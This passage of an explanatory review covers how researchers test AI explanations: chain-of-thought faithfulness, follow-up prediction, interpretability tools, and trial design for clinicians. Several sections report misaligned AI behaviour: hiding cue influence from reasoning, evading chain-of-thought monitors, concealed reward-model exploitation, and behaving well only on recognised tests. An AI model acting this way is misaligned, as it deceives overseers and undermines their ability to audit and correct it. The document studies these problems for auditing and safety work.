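A model's final answer often shows no sign of a cue that is plain in its chain of thought. Young calls this suppression, but the cue may be missing simply because the answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning.

How often the judge found the cue also depended on the kind of cue. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

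These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Young also used a looser method that counted any chain of thought containing telltale words as a mention and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. That method raised the score for the professor cue from 53.9% to 97.3%, presumably because many chains included the professor's name but then gave other grounds for the answer. The wording of the cues may matter too. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young set out to replicate, reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that his cues were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, or the model had changed.

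The score also doesn't measure how often the cues change a model's answer. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B have similar scores, but the cues changed MiniMax's answer in 20.2% of runs and Qwen's in 44.6%. Multiplying each rate by the share of those runs in which the model didn't mention the cue gives hidden influence in roughly 5% of MiniMax's runs and 14% of Qwen's.

A model's answers can also vary from run to run, so the cue may not have caused every switch. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reduces this problem by running each scenario with and without the cue, using the same random seed. It counts a response only if the model took a position with the cue and none without it. Even then, a second judge model gave higher estimates than the first for every model tested.

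Researchers also disagree about whether omitting the hint proves that a chain of thought is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can be accurate but incomplete. But here the omitted hint changed the answer, so a reader who relied on the account would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

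*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises the more practical objection that planted cues sway models less often as the models improve, which leaves the test fewer changed answers to examine. Young's results suggest that this hasn't happened everywhere, since his cues still changed at least a fifth of the answers from every model he tested.

### Cutting and editing the chain of thought

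Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought at all. Lanham and colleagues asked a large language model what percentage of an imaginary people own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the middle of its reasoning and let it continue. The model arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case the written steps clearly affected the answer.

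They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. On algebra problems like this one, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest set right with or without reasoning, so it had little need for the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied, perhaps because such models can answer more questions without a chain of thought.

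Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over no reasoning, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the gain from reasoning. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) combines the results of such cuts into one number. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's answer after only the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ of them. The score is

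$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)$$

where $JS$ measures how far apart two probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal. If the answer is 90% likely from the first token onwards, the score is zero, and the reasoning made no difference to the answer. If the answer stays unlikely until the last few lines, the score is high.

More recent experiments found that a model's answer can depend on only part of its chain of thought. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point at which the reasoning so far was enough to reproduce the model's final answer. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before that point, and the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after it, the answer stayed the same in 95%. The later part often included passages in which the model appeared to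 challenge or recheck its answer. These passages had little or no effect on the result, though a reader would naturally take them as evidence of care.

How much a model's answers depend on its stated reasoning also varies between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single pieces of reasoning on four artificial tasks. On reviews with conflicting signals, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", this changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B. It changed MiniMax-M2.5's answer in at least 66% of cases on every task, including trivial one-word reviews.

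A model has to write down intermediate results when each step of a problem depends on the one before and there are more steps than the network can carry out in a single pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on the most sequential tasks, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its chain of thought, regardless of how developers trained it. Reading a chain of thought is therefore most useful when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without one.

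*CRoS* (2026) observes that cutting a step from a model's reasoning also removes the information in it, so a changed answer doesn't cleanly measure how the model used its reasoning. This problem becomes serious when developers use the test as a training target. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a cut learned to write shorter, less informative chains of reasoning, which left them guessing when part of the text was missing. Rewarding models for changing their answers after an inserted mistake made them explore less and correct themselves less often.

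A model's written reasoning can pass an editing test and still be incomplete. The lender's model could write "debt payments are 45% of income, above the limit of 40%, so refuse" and change its decision whenever somebody edits the 45%. It could still apply a stricter limit in some postcodes without mentioning it. The editing test would miss this, and only changing the postcode would reveal it.

### Predicting the model's other answers

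The third test measures whether a reader can use a model's reasons to predict its answers to related questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It says yes, and explains that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find too, but it says that it isn't.

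Chen and colleagues had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. Human annotators used the explanation to infer the model's answers where they could. On average, about 80% of the inferred answers matched the model's real ones, a share called precision. As a check, the researchers also forced models to defend the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure is sensitive to bad explanations. How plausible people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision (correlation about 0.02). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

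A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well someone could have predicted the answers with no explanation. Mayne and colleagues add this comparison. They had 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, make yes/no judgements about real records, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement on a second record that differed in at most two features. They did this once knowing only the first judgement, and once with the model's explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

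$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, across 7,000 pairs of records. The result held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users, and when they changed the prompts or the set of predictors.

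They then tested whether a model's explanations contain information about the model that an outsider's explanations lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the model's own explanations were more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is evidence of modest self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 models, for instance, the scores were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with an outsider's, so most of the benefit came from information about the case that any competent model could supply.

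About 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so the men died both times. Such cases show that an explanation can hide an objectionable influence, although this wasn't the usual pattern. For predictions of people's income, explanations were more misleading when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

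Explanations sometimes fail to predict a model's answers because the model answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions and estimated that Qwen3-32B's inconsistency would keep any explanation from scoring above 77.8%. Its explanations scored 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the gap between that and a perfect score.

The predictors in that experiment were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before and after seeing its explanation of the first answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A gain that small could be chance, and some of it may have come from taking a second look. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models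 making the same predictions improved far more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, but their predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps another model may therefore be much less useful to a person.

The participants' notes suggest when explanations helped them and when they misled them. One explanation mentioned that eligible pupils get free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant correctly applied the eligibility condition to a follow-up question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

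A system can also have the model write the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models write an altered input that should reverse their answer, then ran the models on it. The study also measured how small the alteration was and how well it matched the evidence that people consider relevant. The lender's model could reply, "With debt payments at 38% of your income, you would have been approved." This claim is specific enough that a single run will usually show whether it is true. If the decision varies between runs, the lender should repeat the test several times.

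### When a good argument is enough

People sometimes object that these tests are too strict, since nobody wants a complete account of billions of calculations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a justification based on content counts as an explanation even if it doesn't trace the computation. People can't report what their neurons did either, and we still accept their reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues instead that a model deserves credit for writing a plausible rationale, which may be useful for communicating or suggesting ideas, but not for identifying what caused the decision.

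Whether a model's stated reasons must match its internal computation depends on the question. Someone who asks why 7.2% is the correct answer is asking about percentages, so a valid calculation is a sufficient answer. The reader can check that calculation even if the model describes the method taught in schools while its internal computation adds or multiplies in some other way. The same is true of a proof, a quotation from a document the reader can open, or code she can run. For these uses a checkable argument is enough, which is Fok and Weld's point about verifiability.

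An applicant who asks why the lender refused her is asking about the model. A sound argument that people with heavy debts often fail to repay won't tell her whether paying off her own debts would change the decision. She doesn't need to know every cause, though. In the invented case, the specific reply left out the postcode but correctly implied that she would be approved with debt payments at 35%, which may be all she wants to know. That omission makes the reply useless to a regulator looking for discrimination, and it would mislead a developer deciding whether the model can be used in another city.

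Reading a chain of thought to catch misconduct also works only if the text contains the true cause of the model's behavior, or at least some trace of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported lower "monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. These findings come largely from adversarial tests, and OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often overall. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning. This is consistent with the editing experiments, in which models depended least on their written reasoning when the questions were easy.

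Future models could write out less of their reasoning for people to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, and that this alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concluded from its tests that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

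## Testing explanations drawn from a model's internal computation

A lender who suspects that a model uses applicants' postcodes can change a postcode and run the model again. Someone who doesn't know what to suspect, or whose model may behave differently when people test it, has a reason to look at the model's activations instead. Researchers mostly do this with probes, sparse autoencoders and traced circuits. These tools support claims of different strength, which researchers test by changing the activations and seeing how the output changes.

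### Probes, features and circuits

The usual probe is a linear classifier. For a list of activations $h$, it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 when the property is present. Suppose the lender trains a probe to detect whether an applicant lives in a poor district, and it is right about 95% of new applicants. The activations then contain information about the district, but the model may not use it. To find out, the lender can remove the direction that the probe reads,

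$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

and let the model finish its computation. If it now refuses fewer people from poor districts, the direction influenced its decisions. The postcode might still be innocent, because the same direction could carry information about income.

Apart from a constant term, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions,

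$$h \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Researchers read the texts for which $f_i$ is largest and give the feature a name, such as "poor district". The name is a claim about when the feature is active. As with the ink feature in the mole example, a claim about what it does needs an intervention, here setting $f_i$ to zero or raising it.

A traced circuit is a claim about the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They used the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They first trained a stand-in for part of the network, using 30 million features that people can often interpret. For each prompt, they then computed an *attribution graph*, which records how strongly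 each active feature raised or lowered others. They pruned the graph and grouped related features by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capital cities to produce the answer. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

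The graph describes the stand-in model, so the researchers tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some tests of this kind can't fail, because holding part of the network at chosen values guarantees that certain internal effects will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied mainly on changes in the model's final output.

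### How the model adds 36 and 59

When the model added 36 and 59, its features formed two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, ending in a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

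That reply justifies the answer, but it is a poor guide to the mistakes the model might make. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry gets 85. If the model's rough estimate were too high, at 103, the two paths would probably combine to give 105, which would be an odd mistake for someone using the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the last-digit feature active outside arithmetic, in an academic citation where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence, in which people identify a mechanism in one task and then confirm it by experiment in another.

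The researchers' medical examples show what a doctor might learn from such an account. In one, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the ribs and raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking about disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about poor appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. The model's written rationale had already named pre-eclampsia, so in this case the circuit confirmed the stated reason but gave the doctor nothing new to act on.

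In another example, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath. The model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that this could reveal an acute heart problem. But the features for such a problem received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell from the graph of the model's computation whether it was comparing diagnoses at all. A doctor who knew this might give the written rationale less weight, though an unclear graph is weak grounds for doubt because many graphs are unclear.

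### How much of a model these methods recover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even these capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The stand-in doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one part of the prompt and not another. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, either the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the tools had missed the plan.

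Since nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, yet they achieved about 71% *explained variance*:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version of the activations $h$, and $\bar{h}$ is their average. A high value means the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. Different sets of parts can add up to nearly the same total, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the parts are the right ones. Artificial data may be harder or easier than the activations of a language model, so the 7% is not an estimate for any real system.

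### A plain probe against sparse features

An incomplete account can still be useful if it helps people do something they couldn't do otherwise. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open models. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

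An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe that used one sparse feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that combined several sparse features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected the sparse-feature probes to generalize better than the ordinary one, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

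The autoencoder seems to have discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on new ones, than a probe trained on the originals. Testing the autoencoder only on familiar prompts would have made the loss look negligible.

The sparse features did help reveal flaws in the data. While inspecting the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. All the questions in their data were in the harmless set, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They removed this and similar quirks before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe and makes the result somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, though they concede they might have found the quirks another way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*,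 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) identified misleading patterns and poor-quality data about as well with simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising early results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong method for comparison.

The successful linear probe explains little. A company can use it to decide which prompts to block, and it needs little compute. But it gives no reason for classing a prompt as harmful, so it works like a second prediction in that decision.

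Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results. In December 2025 it announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now judges work on a model's internals by measurable success at a specified task, and tries simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought. It still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, but advises people who can already name the property they're interested in to build a dataset and study that directly.

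One commenter on the announcement objected that great discoveries rarely come from people who ask what will produce results within ten years. That is a reasonable argument about which research to fund, but a hospital deciding this year whether to rely on an explanation drawn from a model's internal computation needs to know how useful that explanation is now.

### Words that a model is ready to say

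In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that reads a model's activations as a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by measuring how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the network's final activations at that position and later ones. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

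$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying new activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step for choosing words gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", "nine" appeared on the list at later layers, and "seven" at even later ones. Neither number appeared in the output.

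The researchers acknowledge that some link between the list and the model's speech is built in, because they defined the list by its effects on output. A better test is whether these directions matter more than others that represent the same concept. The researchers split the activations for each concept into a part made of word directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, while they replaced one part of the activations for its choice with the same part for a different item. Replacing the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also held the word directions fixed, the effect of replacing the remainder disappeared.

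This is strong evidence about what the model can report, but the word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in its activations. The method handles only concepts that a single token can express, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

A model can also use a property that never appears on the list. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared on the list while it processed the passage. The word did appear when they asked what part of speech would come next. So the postcode may be influencing the lender's decision even if the analyst looks for "postcode" on the list and doesn't find it.

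### Audits for hidden goals

The same method gave hints of hidden goals. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that developers had trained to get high scores from flawed reward models (systems that score a language model's answers during training), the method's output included "reward" and "bias". For a model disposed to write malicious code, the output included "secretly" and "trick". Such words are easier to recognise as clues when you already know what the developers planted, so a fair test needs auditors who don't know.

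Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

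The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it doesn't measure how much the internals contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, and semantic search, which finds text by its meaning without access to activations, worked well in this audit too. To isolate the effect of the internals, the organisers would need to compare many teams that had the same data but differed in whether they had tools for reading activations.

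Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with the same kind of hidden goal. Its training had included a bias towards putting chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the biases of reward models were active in every conversation formatted as a user talking to an assistant, regardless of topic. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables", which is evidence that the hidden goal was a cause of the original answer. But the graph also contained stronger paths to "chocolate" that bypassed these features and seemed to be habits that training had built in. Removing the hidden goal might therefore leave some of the bias in place, which an auditor who treated that goal as the whole explanation would not expect.

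Internal methods had a more direct effect on an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind uses as its leading example. Before releasing the model, Anthropic ran its usual misconduct tests and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. Researchers used the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts as a direction representing "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the misconduct rate rose to about 8%.

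A developer deciding whether to release a model would treat 0% and 8% very differently. The researchers raised the rate without tracing a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction. The meaning of the 8% is somewhat uncertain, because altering a model's activations may cause bad behaviour that it would never otherwise show. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract random directions of the same size and see whether the rate rises just as much.

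Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation. Finding no problem should therefore provide very little reassurance, although finding one and confirming it by intervention is good evidence that it exists.

### Five features and a simulated auditor

Few studies have measured whether descriptions of internal features improve decisions. Guo and colleagues did so in a demonstration of their decision-theoretic framework. They trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless comments. An auditor saw a prompt and one model's response, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. In some conditions the auditor also saw descriptions of the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder.

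| Features described | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With five features, the auditor made about four more correct decisions per hundred. An ideal reasoner could have extracted nearly all the useful information from three features, so the auditor left much of it unused.

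The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, so the result is limited evidence about people. The model had also written the feature descriptions, and it may understand its own phrasing better than a human would. Explanations helped language models far more than they helped people in Hong and Roth's experiment, so a human auditor might gain less than 0.04, though she might also spot a pattern that the model missed.

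The two conditions also used differently worded instructions. Qwen3-14B was told it was a security analyst only when the prompt included feature descriptions. This difference probably doesn't explain the gain, since describing a single feature brought no improvement, but using the same wording in both conditions would have ruled it out.

The task is also narrower than a real audit, because the simulated auditor judged one piece of text at a time. Someone with access to the model could generate a thousand replies and count the toxic ones, which might reveal its training without any internal analysis. A fuller test would compare the features with this kind of sampling.

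### Cheaper investigations and unfamiliar settings

Optimists expect these methods to improve and to take less work. Lindsey and colleagues say that once the graphs are computed, a trained person can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and see the overall picture within one or two hours. Google DeepMind lists researchers' ability to hand some investigations to AI agents as one of the field's successes. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability team, no longer expects to reverse-engineer models fully. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he hoped to pick up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, and to fill the gaps with other methods.

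Those times apply when the method works. If it works on a quarter of prompts, an analyst who wants 300 satisfying accounts has to attempt about 1,200. The successes alone would take 300 to 600 hours, not counting the experiments to confirm them. Agents could make this practical, but they won't make an unreadable graph readable. The prompts that fail may also differ in kind from those that succeed. According to Google DeepMind, most existing techniques struggle with long chains of thought and with models that act through tools, and people increasingly use general-purpose models in both ways.

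The main objection is that an explanation that is right in one setting may be wrong in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this with BERT's neurons in 2021, and the probes that used sparse features had the same problem with new jailbreaks. Even a feature with a stable meaning can play different roles in different contexts. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about the state's law and government. This didn't matter when the model named the capital, but it could matter a great deal in a question about a Texan contract.

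Even so, findings from one investigation can be reused, as the addition feature shows. The researchers needed a complete graph to find it, but they could then look for other texts in which it was active and test its effect there by swapping it. Similarly, an analyst who had found a postcode feature in the lender's model could check whether it is active when the lender starts using the model for mortgages, suppress it and count the decisions that change. This would test whether the known mechanism still operates, but it would not detect a new one that affects only mortgages.

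## Designing a trial that isolates the effect of the explanation

To find out whether explanations help doctors make better decisions, a hospital needs a trial in which two groups of doctors differ only in whether they see the explanation. Testing the explanations against the model isn't enough, because it doesn't measure the doctors' decisions.

### Cases with known outcomes

The hospital first collects past cases whose outcomes it knows, say 400 moles that a laboratory has examined. They should resemble the cases that its doctors really face, in roughly the same proportions. (This is harder than it sounds, because laboratories only examine moles that somebody has cut out. The hospital could add moles that doctors left alone and that looked the same several years later.)

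The doctors also need to know what they are trying to achieve. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know how common each outcome is, how the information on the screen relates to it, and how the researchers will score their answers. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed human decisions with AI support, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. If nobody tells the doctors that one missed melanoma counts as much as ten needless operations, some will try to miss no cancers and others will try to get the most answers right, so their scores will partly reflect different guesses about the goal.

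### Four arms

The hospital then assigns each doctor at random to one of four arms. Doctors in one arm judge the moles without the model. Doctors in the other three see the model's prediction, either by itself, with the explanation, or with a similar-looking explanation that contains nothing useful about the case.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction only, against alone | The value of the prediction |
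| Prediction with explanation, against prediction only | The value of the explanation |
| Prediction with content-free text, against prediction only | The effect of adding any explanation at all |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction with content-free text | The effect of the explanation's content |
| Prediction with explanation, against alone | The prediction and the explanation together |

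Researchers sometimes make only the last of these comparisons. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial in which five anaesthetists tried to predict dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its explanations than with their own knowledge, but no arm had the model without explanations, so the trial provides no evidence about whether the explanations helped.

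Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked online workers to judge from photographs whether a plate of food exceeded a given fat content. People working alone were right 46% of the time. With recommendations from a simulated AI they were right 68% of the time, and with both recommendations and explanations, 74%. Without the group that received only recommendations, the whole 28-point gain could have been attributed to the explanations, although 22 points came from the recommendations.

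*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few studies of explanations include a content-free arm. Such arms matter because any extra material may slow the reader down or make the model look more competent. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel-review trial, even random highlights raised accuracy by 7 points. Content can also matter a lot. In an experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people found content-free and useful explanations about equally satisfying, but solved puzzles significantly better with the useful ones.

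A convincing content-free explanation is difficult to write. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried two kinds with professional fraud analysts who were checking online purchases. One listed random features of the purchase, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in its time stamp. The analysts rated the quality of the information much lower in both cases, so they probably noticed something was wrong. In place of a language model's paragraph, the hospital could use a general description of how such models classify moles, matching the real explanations in length and tone. This would be harder to spot than a paragraph about a different patient.

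Every arm that shows the AI's predictions must show the same ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o for explanations in three styles and kept only cases in which it made the same prediction each time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used two models in a trial with visual puzzles. The written explanations came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions and the heatmaps with those of a specialised network, while the prediction-only arm had an equal mix. Any difference between these arms could partly reflect the kinds of mistake each model made.

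### What to measure

The main measure is decision quality. Over $n$ decisions, with actions $a_i$, states $s_i$ and utility $u$ as in the biopsy example, it is

$$Q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(a_i, s_i)$$

and the value of the explanation is $Q$ in the explanation arm minus $Q$ in the prediction-only arm. When all errors are equally bad, $Q$ is simply accuracy.

The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that letting a fraudulent purchase through cost the shop three times the purchase price, including penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud, while blocking a genuine purchase cost about 0.8 times its price. Seeing the model's score raised the analysts' accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, mainly because they blocked fewer genuine purchases. That was the less costly error, so the share of revenue lost to wrong decisions hardly changed.

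Two further measures show where a change in accuracy comes from:

$$A = \frac{\text{right outputs followed}}{\text{right outputs}}, \qquad E = \frac{\text{wrong outputs replaced by the right answer}}{\text{wrong outputs}}$$

$A$ is agreement when the model is right and $E$ is error recovery. If the model is right in a share $q$ of cases, people's accuracy is

$$qA + (1-q)E$$

In the following invented results, the model is right about 70 of 100 moles and there are two possible answers.

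| | Prediction only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong outputs corrected, of 30 | 18 | 11 |
| All outputs followed, of 100 | 68 | 82 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 74 | 74 |

Doctors follow the model 14 more times with the explanation, but their accuracy is unchanged because half of the extra agreement is with wrong outputs. Reporting only that $A$ rose from 80% to 90% would make the explanation look like a success.

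Doctors should also state how confident they are in each decision. If $c_i$ is that confidence as a probability, and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, their overconfidence is

$$O = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)$$

If average confidence in the example rose from 75% to 85%, overconfidence would rise from 1 point to 11. Many trials measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and researchers can't subtract accuracy from those ratings. They can still check whether people are more confident in their right decisions than in their wrong ones.

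The last measure is the time from when the case appears to the final decision. Marusich and colleagues displayed their explanations word by word and started timing only when the text was complete. In the prediction-only arm, they started timing as soon as the prediction appeared. The recorded times therefore leave out the reading people did while the text was appearing, which would take up time in a busy clinic.

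### How many people

Suppose doctors who see only the prediction are right 70% of the time, and the hospital would introduce explanations if they raised this to 73%. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. With $p = 0.70$ and a difference $d = 0.03$, each arm needs about

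$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.21}{0.0009} \approx 3{,}700$$

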